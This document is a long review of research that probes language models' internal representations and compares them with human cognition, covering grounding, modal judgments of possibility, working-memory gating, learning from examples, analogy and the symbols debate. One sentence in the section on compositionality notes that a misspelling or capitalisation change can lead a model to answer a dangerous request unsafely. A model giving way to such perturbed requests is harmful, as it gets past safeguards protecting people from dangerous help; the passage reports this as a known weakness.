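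These studies all compare representations without changing them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a causal test. For each word, the method finds the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, largely aligned these directions between language and vision models. When the researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model, the model's output named a different object for that region but not for others. This is the kind of evidence Pavlick asks for, because the shared structure changes what the model does. However, a vision-language model has already learned to connect pictures with words, so the result does not show that a model trained only on pictures would respond the same way.

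### Matching structure and reference

Even a perfect match between vision and language models would not determine what a text-only model's words refer to. In Patel and Pavlick's control, GPT-3 did as well when "north" meant east as when it meant north, so the examples in the prompt, not the model's knowledge of how directions relate, determined which direction "north" named. The experiment supports Bender and Koller on reference but counts against the idea that text teaches nothing useful about grounded concepts.

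Bender and Koller had considered a similar case, translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. They wrote that if such systems became accurate, this would show that translation does not require understanding. Relations within one language can match relations within another even if neither language is linked to the world.

Most families of concepts are less symmetrical than compass directions, though, and there may be only one way to match a whole vocabulary to the world that preserves all the relations between concepts. In that case, a system with a large body of text and many unlabelled photographs could in principle work out which words go with which pictures. Bender and Koller considered this task hopeless. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study that matched images and words without paired examples, but only on two sets of 100 categories,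 and they argue that such results do not scale to realistic collections.

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning includes what a speaker intends, so matching words with pictures would also cover only part of it. Li and colleagues list philosophers and linguists who grant language models inferential meaning, which consists of relations among words, but not reference. Others think a chatbot's words can refer to things because it talks with people whose words do. Pavlick argued in 2023 that a language model could represent meaning without direct grounding.

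The experiments are consistent with the view that grounding could be a modest addition to what text teaches, but they don't show how modest. Given 20 examples, GPT-3 still got most unseen directions wrong. Li and colleagues used about 5,000 pairs to place roughly two thirds of new concepts within a hundred words of the right one.

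## Telling the improbable from the impossible

Language models learn from fantasy novels, jokes and nonsense as well as reports of real events. A model could therefore learn how words relate to one another, and even which pictures they match, without learning which events could happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge inside language models. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick worked with Jennifer Hu, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and two Google DeepMind researchers, including Pavlick's former student Roma Patel.

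### Four ways to chill a drink

The researchers sorted events into four modal categories, which concern whether something could happen. The sentence "Someone chilled a drink using…" has an ending for each:

- Ice makes the event probable, meaning possible and common.
- Snow makes it improbable, meaning possible but uncommon.
- Fire makes it impossible. The event breaks a law of nature, though it might happen in a world with other laws.
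- "Yesterday" makes it inconceivable. Nobody can judge whether the event is possible in any world, because chilling requires a physical thing or substance and a day is neither.

Psychologists use such judgments to study intuitive theories, the rough principles people use to predict how objects, animals and other people will behave. Most people can't state these principles, but their judgments reveal them. In a 2019 study, John McCoy and Tomer Ullman asked people how difficult different magic spells would be. People tended to rate a spell as harder the more it violated their intuitive physics, so conjuring a frog out of nothing counted as harder than teleporting one. Nobody has seen either spell work, so the ratings must come from people's ideas about how the world works. Similar judgments from a language model could show which constraints it has learned from text.

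### Why probability is a poor guide

The simplest way to get a judgment from a language model is to compare the probabilities it gives to two sentences. For a model that reads from left to right,

*log P(sentence) = sum of log P(each word, given the words before it)*

and researchers count the model as right if the more plausible sentence scores higher. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, gave a test of this kind to five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT. The models preferred "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher", and similar pairs, 93% to 98% of the time. They did worse when the second event was only unlikely, as when a boy tutors his nanny. On those pairs they scored 74% to 84%, compared with 95% for people.

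The probabilities also reflected much besides plausibility. Kauf and colleagues replaced the words with near-synonyms, so that an instructor purchased a computer. People's ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.90, while the models' scores had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. They concluded that a sentence's raw probability can't directly measure its plausibility. But probes trained on the models' activations could separate plausible from implausible sentences, which suggested that the models held more information about plausibility than their probabilities showed.

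Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, then found a case in which models' probabilities were systematically wrong. They compared "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which makes no literal sense but fits the topic of cars. On pairs like this, every model they tested gave the possible sentence the higher probability no more often than chance. Larger models did no better. Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters did not rise above chance at any point in training. Michaelov and colleagues concluded that the models rely partly on whether a word is related to its context.

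Both studies labeled their least plausible sentences impossible, but those sentences described lifeless things doing what only living beings can do. Lepori and colleagues class such sentences as inconceivable, because the verb requires a different kind of subject. The earlier results therefore provided little evidence about the difference between an improbable event, such as chilling a drink with snow, and an impossible one, such as chilling it with fire.

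### A direction for each distinction

Lepori and colleagues started with sentence pairs from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). The sentences in a pair differ only in the part that changes the category, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". Hu and colleagues estimate that sentences in all four categories are about equally rare in ordinary text, so a model can't sort them by frequency alone.

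The researchers ran both sentences of a pair through a model, saved the vector at the final full stop and subtracted one from the other. The average of these differences over many pairs is a modal difference vector:

*v = average of (r₊ − r₋)*

Here *r₊* might be the vector for a probable sentence and *r₋* the vector for its impossible partner. For a new pair, the researchers multiply each sentence's vector by *v* and classify the sentence with the larger result as the probable one.

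Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence's vector has only two numbers. A sentence about a bridge made of steel gives (3, 1) and one about a bridge made of soup gives (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). A sentence about a drink chilled with ice gives (4, 5) and one about a drink chilled with fire gives (2, 4), a difference of (2, 1). The average difference is (2, 0). If two new sentences about cakes give (1, 7) and (−1, 8), their dot products with that average are 2 and −2, so the first counts as probable. The second number mostly reflects the topic, which both sentences in a pair share, so it drops out of the average.

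The team made a vector for each of the six pairs of categories and chose the best layer for each by cross-validation, testing on sentences left out of the averaging. They did this in 11 models: four versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. For comparison, they classified the same sentences by probability, by random directions, and by principal components, the directions along which each model's activations vary most on Wikipedia text.

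A vector could succeed on Hu and colleagues' sentences by picking up something peculiar to them. The impossible ones all break physical laws, and the inconceivable ones all put something abstract where the verb needs something concrete. The researchers therefore tested the vectors, unchanged, on three other sets:

- Goulding, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *The Development of Modal Intuitions*, supplied events that are impossible for other reasons, such as a person being born with two wings.
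- Kauf and colleagues' set tested word order, since the laptop that buys the teacher consists of the same words as the teacher who buys the laptop.
- The set that Michaelov and colleagues had used tested relatedness. In one pair, a traveller funds scientific research in the improbable sentence and a microscope funds it in the inconceivable one.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or beat probability on every distinction in the new sets, sometimes by a wide margin, and they also beat the other two baselines. They were reliable on both trick sets, while each rival method handled at most one. Probability handled reordered words but was misled by the microscope example, and principal components did the reverse. *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, Brown University's press account of the study, puts accuracy at roughly 85%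 even on the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible, where guessing gives 50%. Only Goulding and colleagues' set contains both of those categories, so it is the only evidence that this distinction carries over to new sentences.

In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors did worse and beat probability in only some comparisons. Probability was better at telling probable sentences from inconceivable ones, so these models seem to have no single direction that covers both abstract nouns and inanimate buyers. Size may not be the whole explanation, because four of the six small models were versions of GPT-2, which is several years older than the others.

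### Coarse distinctions first

Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions appeared in a consistent order on Hu and colleagues' sentences, from small models to large ones, from early layers to late ones, and from early checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to later ones. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, perhaps because text gives strong clues about which kinds of noun a verb accepts. Next they separated probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Hu and colleagues had already seen the same order during training in the models' surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a sentence. Surprisal did not change much with model size, whereas the internal vectors improved.

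Children also find the last of these distinctions hard. Preschoolers know that nobody can walk through a wall, but they usually also deny that anyone could keep a lion as a pet or drink onion juice. To test whether children misunderstand the question, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, also asked four- to seven-year-olds whether such events had ever happened and whether someone who described them could be telling the truth. The children mostly said no to these questions too.

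Very young children may still recognize the difference when they see events happen. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, showed nearly identical events to 335 children aged two and three, then tested what they learned. Children learned a new object's name much better after seeing an impossible event. Andrew Shtulman, a psychologist who was not involved, told WHQR (2024) that children are worse at the distinction when they can't see physical evidence. Language models are given only sentences, so it is fairer to compare them with the children who answered questions.

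Even so, the parallel is loose. Children mistakenly call improbable events impossible. The vectors can't show whether a model does the same, because the test only measures which of two sentences is more impossible and doesn't establish whether either one is impossible. Earlier research also suggests that neural networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones whatever the subject, so the order in which these distinctions emerge may only reflect how different the categories are.

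### Where people disagree

So far, the category the researchers assigned has counted as correct, but people don't always agree with it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, participants labelled impossible events nonsense 24% of the time and inconceivable events impossible 16% of the time. Lepori and colleagues asked whether the vectors could predict such disagreement.

They measured how far each sentence lies along three vectors (probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable) and used the three numbers, *p₁* to *p₃*, to predict how people's answers would divide. When the choice is only between "possible" and "impossible", the prediction has the form

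*P(possible) = σ(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + b)*

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* to people's answers about all the events except one, predicted the answers for that one, and repeated this for every event. The table shows some of Goulding and colleagues' events, with estimates from Gemma 2 9B.

| "Someone is about to…" | People who said it was possible | Estimate from the vectors | Estimate from sentence probability |
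|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 97% | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The estimates from the vectors fall as the events become less possible, though 0.25 is still high for five years without sleep. The estimates from probability hardly change, and they are higher for five days than for five hours. Lepori and colleagues chose these examples for illustration, but the vectors also predicted human judgments better than the baselines did across three sets of judgments.

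One of the measures they used was entropy, which is high when people are divided:

*entropy = −(p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))*

When 53% of people say "possible", the entropy of the answers is close to its maximum of 1 bit, and when 5% do, it is about 0.29 bits. The vectors' predicted entropies correlated with the real ones better than the baselines' did, so the vectors captured some of people's uncertainty in addition to the majority view.

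These results depend partly on a regression, however. The 67% possibility rating for staying awake for five days comes from a formula whose weights the researchers fitted to people's answers, not directly from Gemma. The random directions and principal components also had three numbers and fitted weights but did worse, so the vectors do contain information relevant to human judgment. But the fit does not show that the model itself combines that information as people do.

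### Picturing the impossible

Psychologists have not settled whether inconceivable events are simply less likely than impossible ones or different in kind. People in Hu and colleagues' study gave both a likelihood close to zero, so likelihood alone can hardly explain how they tell the two apart. The vectors offer some evidence for a difference in kind, because removing any one of the three made predictions of the four-way judgments significantly worse. That would be surprising if all four categories lay on a single scale.

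Lepori and colleagues compared the vectors with people's ratings of sentences to find out what the vectors represent. The ratings included 2,000 varied sentences rated for qualities such as grammaticality, emotion and how easy they were to picture. Positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought the events were. The improbable–impossible vector was hard to interpret because it correlated with several ratings. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easily people could picture the sentence and whether it made them think of physical objects or places.

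This suggested that people may tell impossible events from inconceivable ones by trying to imagine them. Most people can picture someone holding a drink over a fire to cool it, but nobody can picture someone cooling a drink with "yesterday". The idea resembles an old philosophical view, associated with David Hume, that links what is possible to what people can conceive. Psychologists had mainly studied how imagination helps people tell possible events from impossible ones. Lane et al. (2016), for example, asked how imagining an event affects children's judgment of whether it could happen. Lepori and colleagues know of no work on whether imagination helps people tell impossible events from inconceivable ones.

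A simpler explanation for the correlation is that the vector separates concrete from abstract language. The inconceivable sentences used to build it put abstract things, such as a sigh or yesterday, where a concrete thing belongs, and a direction that did only that would also correlate with pictures, objects and places. The other test sets can't rule this out because none contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences. For the same reason, this vector is the only one of the six that the researchers did not test as a classifier on new material. An experiment on people could avoid this problem by using inconceivable events made entirely of concrete things, like the laptop that buys a teacher.

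### Reading a direction and using it

A vector that sorts sentences correctly may still play no part in what the model does, as Xun's tests on the Pythia models suggested. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, because according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the direction that reads a feature out of a network can be almost perpendicular to the one that represents it, unless the lengths of both vectors stay close to 1.

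Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found a gap between the information available in Gemma 3 4B and the model's behaviour. The model had to label 85 statements, such as "This sentence is false", as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or undetermined. It got 55.3% right and labelled 58 of the statements paradoxical. Yet a probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with 79% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. Lee described the probe as evidence of "accessibility, not use".

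Lepori and colleagues tried an intervention in which they multiplied a modal difference vector by five and added it to the residual stream while Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B continued 30 sentence openings. For an opening about protecting a garden, Gemma suggested a fence or a net without the vector, a giant inflatable with the improbable vector, a cloud with the impossible one, and a smile with the inconceivable one. Other attempts failed. With the inconceivable vector added, Llama still wrote about hitting a ball with a bat or a club. On average, the surprisal of the new continuations under the unaltered model rose in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable.

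The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they compared the results only with those of the unmodified model. A random push of the same strength might also make a model write strange things. The order could arise in the same way if the vectors for more distant categories are longer, since multiplying all the vectors by five would then make those categories disturb the model more. Pushing with random vectors of matched length would test both possibilities. So would removing the direction and checking whether the model loses the distinction, as the group did with circuits for grammatical number.

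Brown University's press account goes further than these experiments in reporting that models develop "something like an understanding" of the real world. Lepori is more careful there, citing "some evidence" that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The paper claims that models represent the difference between reality and fantasy to a greater extent than earlier research implied. Its results support that claim well, because the vectors succeeded on the same sentences where probability had failed.

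The causal part is less certain, because a model could learn that people treat a drink chilled with fire as impossible without representing what fire does to a drink. To test this, Lepori and colleagues propose writing sentences that describe controlled violations of different physical laws and checking which ones the vectors classify as impossible. A model that had learned only which phrases sound impossible should become unreliable on violations that nobody has written about.

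## Network mechanisms as hypotheses about human learning and memory

The experiments so far used ideas about the mind to study networks. The Brown group also treats mechanisms in networks as possible explanations of how people think. A cognitive model has to predict behaviour in detail, including people's mistakes and what slows them down, much as the modal vectors predicted how people would divide over unlikely events. It also has to propose a mechanism that an experiment could disprove.

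As Pavlick had argued, prediction alone explains little, and *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that researchers could replace one black box, the brain, with another. But networks have an advantage over purely verbal theories, according to *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (2023). Networks perform the tasks themselves, so they make a testable prediction for any input, and one model's failure helps researchers build a better one.

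### Gates in working memory

Working memory briefly holds information while a person uses it. Frank and other neuroscientists have proposed that circuits linking the prefrontal cortex with deeper brain structures act as gates. An input gate controls whether a new item enters memory and which group of neurons stores it. An output gate controls which stored item affects the next response.

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, adapted a task that psychologists had designed to test this theory. Memory has two slots, or registers, each holding one symbol. At every step the network sees an instruction, a register and a symbol, and must judge whether the symbol matches the one in that register. Afterwards, "store" puts the new symbol in the register and "ignore" leaves the register alone. Suppose that register 0 starts with A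 and register 1 with B:

| Step | Right answer | Registers 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| store, register 0, C | different | C, B |
| store, register 1, B | same | C, B |
| ignore, register 1, A | different | C, B |
| ignore, register 0, C | same | C, B |

Always answering "different" is right about 66% of the time, and the best shortcut the researchers tried scored 80%. They trained a transformer with two layers, each with two attention heads, until it was right every time.

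An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and collects the values in proportion to how well they match:

*update at position i = sum over positions k of (queryᵢ · keyₖ) × valueₖ*

A key is like the label on a drawer, and a query is like a request for a particular label. In the trained network, the first layer combined the parts of each step into one vector. In the second layer, keys from "store" steps received 86.8% of the attention and keys from "ignore" steps received 0.4%, much as an input gate would block the ignored symbols.

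The researchers used path patching to test whether the keys and queries caused this. When they changed "store" to "ignore" only in one step's second-layer keys, attention moved away from that step in every test example. When they changed the register only in the query, the network looked up the other register and always answered according to that register's contents. The keys therefore acted as input gates and the queries as output gates.

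Some likeness was to be expected, because the task requires selective storage and a transformer already has keys and queries. But a network can do well without such clean gates. Another 20 networks, trained from different random starting weights, all scored at least 94% on the task. Of the five with perfect accuracy, three passed both patching tests less than halfway through training. Many of the others never passed both, and some scored as low as 49% on the tests.

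The study shows that gating can emerge from training alone, but it tested no people and made no new prediction about them. Traylor and colleagues call transformers obviously bad models of how people process sequences, because a transformer can look back at everything it has seen. Training also took 100,000 sequences, each repeated 60 times. The researchers did not test more registers or new symbols, so it is unclear how general the mechanism is.

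### Learning from examples in two ways

People sometimes learn better when related examples are grouped and sometimes when they are mixed. In one experiment, people learned to sort lines into two categories. When one feature determined the category, such as whether a line was short or long, they did better by 0.47 standard deviations with blocked training, in which all the examples of one category came before the other. When the category depended on a combination of length and angle that is hard to put into words, they did better by 0.33 standard deviations with interleaved (shuffled) training.

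Many psychologists explain this with two learning systems, one that looks for rules and one that adjusts gradually. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, argue that a single network can produce both effects. It can learn in context, from examples in its prompt, or in its weights, which training adjusts as follows:

*change in a weight = −learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight*

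If the network already answers correctly from the prompt, the error is close to zero and the weights hardly change, so in-weight learning takes over only when in-context learning fails.

The researchers first trained transformers with random weights on the sorting task. These networks could learn only in their weights. Blocked training caused catastrophic forgetting, in which learning the second category overwrites what the weights stored about the first. Other networks first practised on 12,000 similar tasks, a form of meta-learning, and then received 32 examples of a new task in the prompt. An earlier version of the study by Russin and colleagues gives these accuracies:

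| Task and order of examples | In weights only (studied items) | In context only (new items) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, blocked | 50.0% | 99.1% |
| One feature, interleaved | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Combination, blocked | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Combination, interleaved | 97.9% | 62.8% |

The team then let the practised networks change their weights as well. On the combination task, the networks reached 100% with interleaved examples and 61.8% with blocked ones. Like people, this kind of network learned the simple rule better from blocked examples and the combination better from interleaved ones.

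However, the match depends on when the researchers measured accuracy. They measured the blocking advantage before any change in the weights and the interleaving advantage after training. On the simple rule, in-weight learning quickly made up for the harm done by interleaving. The researchers had also built in the blocking advantage by using only simple rules and blocked examples in all 12,000 practice tasks. Further experiments confirmed that this choice determined when the advantage appeared.

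To see whether it could arise without such a choice, Russin and colleagues turned to language models and a second human experiment. People learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid, where colour determined one coordinate and the animal determined the other. Someone who knew where blue things and alligators went could therefore place a blue alligator. After studying nine of the 25 combinations, 47 of 58 people worked out the rest when the examples were blocked, compared with 36 of 60 when they were interleaved. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also placed new combinations well without specific training for the task, and did better with blocked examples. Networks that learned only by changing their weights failed on new combinations.

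The researchers suspect that language models acquire the blocking advantage from human writing, which tends to put related examples together. Human habits of thought may have shaped that writing, which makes the comparison with people harder to interpret. The study cannot show whether people's blocking advantage comes from the brain's structure, such as its limited working memory, or from experience.

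The theory also implies a trade-off between flexibility and retention. In earlier experiments by Frank and others, people learned quickly when they had few items to hold in working memory, but they remembered less later. Their brain activity showed weaker error signals during this fast learning. Russin and colleagues imitated a heavier memory load by randomly hiding examples in the prompt from the network's attention. Hiding more examples made the network generalise worse at first and make more errors. The extra errors caused larger weight changes, so the network later recalled more without the prompt. The trade-off follows almost directly from the equation above, but Russin and colleagues knew of no earlier single model that explained both sides of it.

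Other mechanisms can also produce the blocking advantage. The network in *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) does so by keeping separate representations for different contexts, such as a bar and a café. Russin and colleagues reply that their account is broadly consistent with such models and also produces the interleaving advantage on other tasks. Their theory predicts that people would learn better from interleaved examples if the animal grid were rotated by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates. The original experiment on people did not include a rotated grid.

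### The two kinds of learning in people

Researchers outside Brown have tested a related prediction on people. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and several small transformers on the same kind of puzzle. Seven pictures and seven numbers alternated around a ring, with another picture in the centre. The right answer was the number three steps clockwise from the ring picture that matched the central one. A learner could discover this rule or memorise which number went with each picture.

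The researchers varied how often each picture appeared during training:

*probability of the picture ranked r ∝ 1 / r^α*

When *α* is 0, all pictures are equally common. When it is 4, a single picture accounts for about 92% of trials. People trained with *α* = 0 were right 85.7% of the time on new pictures, where they needed the rule, but only 7.3% of the time, about chance, when they had to answer from memory. With *α* = 4, the figures were 17.0% and 97.4%. Transformers showed nearly the same reversal. The researchers replicated the experiment in a preregistered study with new participants.

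The researchers also looked for a mechanism common to transformers and people. In the transformers, one attention head linked each number to its picture, and the next head searched for the picture that matched the one in the centre. To see what people did, the researchers blurred the screen and let 40 participants reveal small parts of it with a mouse. Those trained with *α* = 0 typically found the matching picture and then moved to the correct number. The steps are similar, but the transformer links all seven pairs at once, while people link only the pair they need.

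Training order affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repetitive ones later learned the rule better than people trained in the reverse order, and memorised the pictures equally well. The researchers had preregistered this prediction too. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. This difference matters for the Brown account, which attributes the interleaving advantage to forgetting. Russin and colleagues accept that the brain probably limits such forgetting, but suggest that enough may remain to explain the modest effect in people.

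### Analogies with words and symbols

Chatbots allow a direct comparison with people on more complex reasoning, although their developers often keep the models' internals private. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, gave puzzles to 194 people, mostly Brown undergraduates, and to several language models. In one puzzle, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the task is to find what goes with "oval". The expected answer is c c, because an oval is a stretched circle, just as a rectangle is a stretched square.

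The best models at the time, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, did not do significantly worse than people on the basic puzzles. Changing the puzzles revealed differences:

- Reordering the lines lowered the models' scores but not people's.
- Adding an irrelevant line, such as "pillow" with A P, lowered everyone's scores by about 25 points.
- Replacing all the words with unrelated ones lowered people's scores by about 15 points, Claude's by about 50 and GPT-4's by 40 to 60. People apparently ignored the words and completed the pattern of symbols. GPT-4 could do this as well as people when there were no words.

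The last difference was statistically significant but is based on only 14 people. In one version of the test, every participant got everything right, and the researchers could not identify why. Small changes to the instructions also raised GPT-4's score on symbols alone from about 20% to about 100%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. The human baseline also varies, since people recruited online scored 10 to 20 points lower than the students in most conditions.

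In a second experiment, the symbols depended on properties of the words. For example, an animal got one symbol per leg, with stars for mammals and exclamation marks for other animals. Claude 3 matched people in all four versions. GPT-4 did badly when it had to count, which Musker and colleagues attribute to poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning.

Models that scored like people did not always make the same kinds of mistakes. In the first experiment, 55.6% of people's errors and 50.2% of GPT-4's combined symbols from the puzzle in the wrong way, compared with 27.6% of Claude 3's, even though Claude 3 matched people's scores in more conditions than GPT-4 did. A cognitive model is incomplete unless it predicts the kinds of errors people make as well as how often they make them.

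Musker and colleagues distinguish "how-possibly" explanations, which describe a process that could produce an ability, from "how-actually" explanations, which describe the process that does produce it in people. They think language models may offer a how-possibly explanation of analogy but are unlikely to offer a how-actually one. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), a model and a person can match at one level of analysis and differ at another.

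Another objection is that language models learn from orders of magnitude more words than a child hears. Musker and colleagues accept that the models do not plausibly explain how children develop analogical reasoning. But they argue that if a general-purpose network can acquire the ability mostly by predicting text, theories that require special innate structure need stronger evidence. This argument supports the possibility of learning analogical reasoning without such structure, though it gives little reason to think that people learn it the same way.

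Matching errors are stronger evidence of a shared process than matching successes, since there are usually many ways to be wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and 46 open-weight models made similar mistakes in everyday causal reasoning when a one-word change altered the right answer. But language models learn to imitate what people write, so they could pick up people's typical mistakes without sharing the process behind them.

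### Changes of mind between layers

Researchers can also compare how people and models arrive at an answer. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used questions with a tempting wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before Springfield. The researchers applied the logit lens to 18 language models to see which answer each layer favoured:

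*lead after layer ℓ = log P(correct answer) − log P(tempting answer)*

They measured the time to decision, the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, and the change of mind, which compares the lowest lead with the final one. If the lowest lead is below zero,

*change of mind = min(0, final lead) − lowest lead*

If the lead falls to −3 and ends at 2, the score is 0 − (−3) = 3. If it ends at −1, the score is 2.

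Models generally took longer to settle on an answer when a question had a tempting wrong one. They also switched answers more, except on questions about gender stereotypes and logical arguments. On questions about capital cities, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the right one later. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the tempting city in all layers, while the largest, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, favoured the right one throughout.

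The researchers then tested whether such measures predict human behaviour. They recorded 56 people typing the names of capitals, including their pauses and use of the backspace key, and 41 others choosing between two cities. They also used existing data on people classifying animals, judging arguments and recognising distorted pictures, and tested two vision models on the pictures. For each model, they predicted people's accuracy or response times from its final layer alone, then added one measure of how its preferences had developed across the layers. In many cases the added measure improved the prediction, so the path to the answer contained extra information about human difficulty.

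Larger models predicted people better than smaller ones did on choosing capitals and judging arguments, but worse on classifying animals. A model that goes straight to the right answer gives little indication of where people will hesitate.

This evidence is only correlational, and many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost none of the variation between questions. With so many combinations, some similarities between models and people could appear by chance. Hu and colleagues started from a hypothesis about tempting answers, which they drew from theories of human reasoning and had explored in earlier work, but their second experiment was a broad search. They also did not change the models' layers to test whether the early preference for a wrong answer affects the final answer. They leave open whether one run of a model corresponds to one person's thinking or to an average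 over many people. One of their suggestions for future work is to use the models to predict which new questions people will find difficult, which would guard against choosing similarities after the fact.

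## Whether the learned structure amounts to symbols

A network could predict people's answers, and even some of their mistakes, without containing anything Fodor would have called a symbol. The Brown experiments found parts that networks use and sometimes reuse, but didn't settle whether those parts are symbols. Researchers take three positions on that question.

Eliminativists think networks make symbols unnecessary. Several connectionists of the 1980s, including David Rumelhart and James McClelland, wanted to explain thought in terms of units and weights, and regarded symbolic theories as at best rough summaries of what these do. Implementationalists think a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988. Limitivists, who follow the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, think networks approximate symbol systems. A network might come closer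 to a symbol system as it grows or trains for longer, but in practice it never matches one exactly.

People who hold these positions can agree about everything a system does. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, illustrate this with a tiny language that the philosopher Gareth Evans described, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might know what the 20 names and predicates mean and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, and both understand every sentence. Evans thought a researcher could in principle look for the structure inside each speaker. If that weren't possible, the researcher could teach both speakers a sentence with a new name and check whether they understand the name with the other nine predicates. Psychologists have mostly had to rely on behavioural tests like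 this.

### The behaviour that pointed to symbols

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake, Thomas McCoy, Pavlick and Taylor Webb argue that such tests no longer decide the matter. They say cognitive scientists inferred symbols in the mind from three features of human behaviour: compositionality, productivity and strong inductive biases (assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some solutions over others). Neural networks now show all three when judged by the same standards as people, they argue, so these features no longer favour a symbolic account of human mental processes over one based on networks.

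As evidence of compositionality, they point out that language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in training. Models still fail in piecemeal ways. For example, a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. But people also depart from rules, and knowledge of the world interferes with how both people and models judge whether an argument is logically valid.

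The evidence for productivity includes an analysis of text generated by GPT-2. About 67% of its sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and the new structures generally followed the rules of English. However, many networks do badly on sequences longer than those in training. People also struggle with sentences that contain several nested clauses, which some researchers attribute to limited memory rather than a lack of productivity. Limited memory may also explain some of the networks' failures.

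The premise is weakest for inductive biases. Told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid, one learner might guess that "3, 4 → 5" is too, while another, who expects valid strings to reuse the same characters, might guess "3, 4 → 3". Language models can pick up rules from a few examples in a prompt, but only after training on trillions of words. People need an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, and models trained on that many produce much less impressive language. Griffiths and colleagues accept this as evidence that the models lack human-like biases, but reply that training changes a network's biases, so a pretrained network can learn quickly where an untrained one cannot. This answers the claim that only a symbolic system could learn as adults do, but it is a weaker explanation of how children learn from so little data.

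If people and networks behave alike but nobody knows how the networks produce that behaviour, the similarity can't show whether people use symbols.

### Practice at generalising

Networks became better at these tests partly through meta-learning, or practice on many small problems. Griffiths and colleagues describe problems in which a network is given a few objects and has to pick out new ones from the same category. If the right answers always depend on one feature, such as shape or colour, the network learns to use that feature to categorise objects in new problems. It can store this tendency in its starting weights, as Gupta and colleagues' networks did, or keep its weights fixed and apply the tendency to examples in its prompt.

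Russin and colleagues call the slow adjustment of weights the outer loop and learning from the prompt the inner loop. A new combination may be unlike anything in the prompt, but the network has probably trained on many problems of the same kind in the outer loop. A critic could therefore say that these networks never generalise beyond their training. Russin and colleagues reply that, if so, the behaviour that psychologists took as a sign of compositionality doesn't require generalising beyond training. People may not generalise beyond their training either, since they reliably fail on some motor tasks that differ from what they have practised.

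If people acquire compositionality through meta-learning, older children should be better at it than younger ones. Existing studies suggest that the ability to combine rules does improve with age, but better memory or schooling could produce the same improvement.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues still see a place for symbols, and they use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to say where. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. For example, the two ways of computing *a² − b²* that circuit probing distinguished are different algorithms for the same problem.

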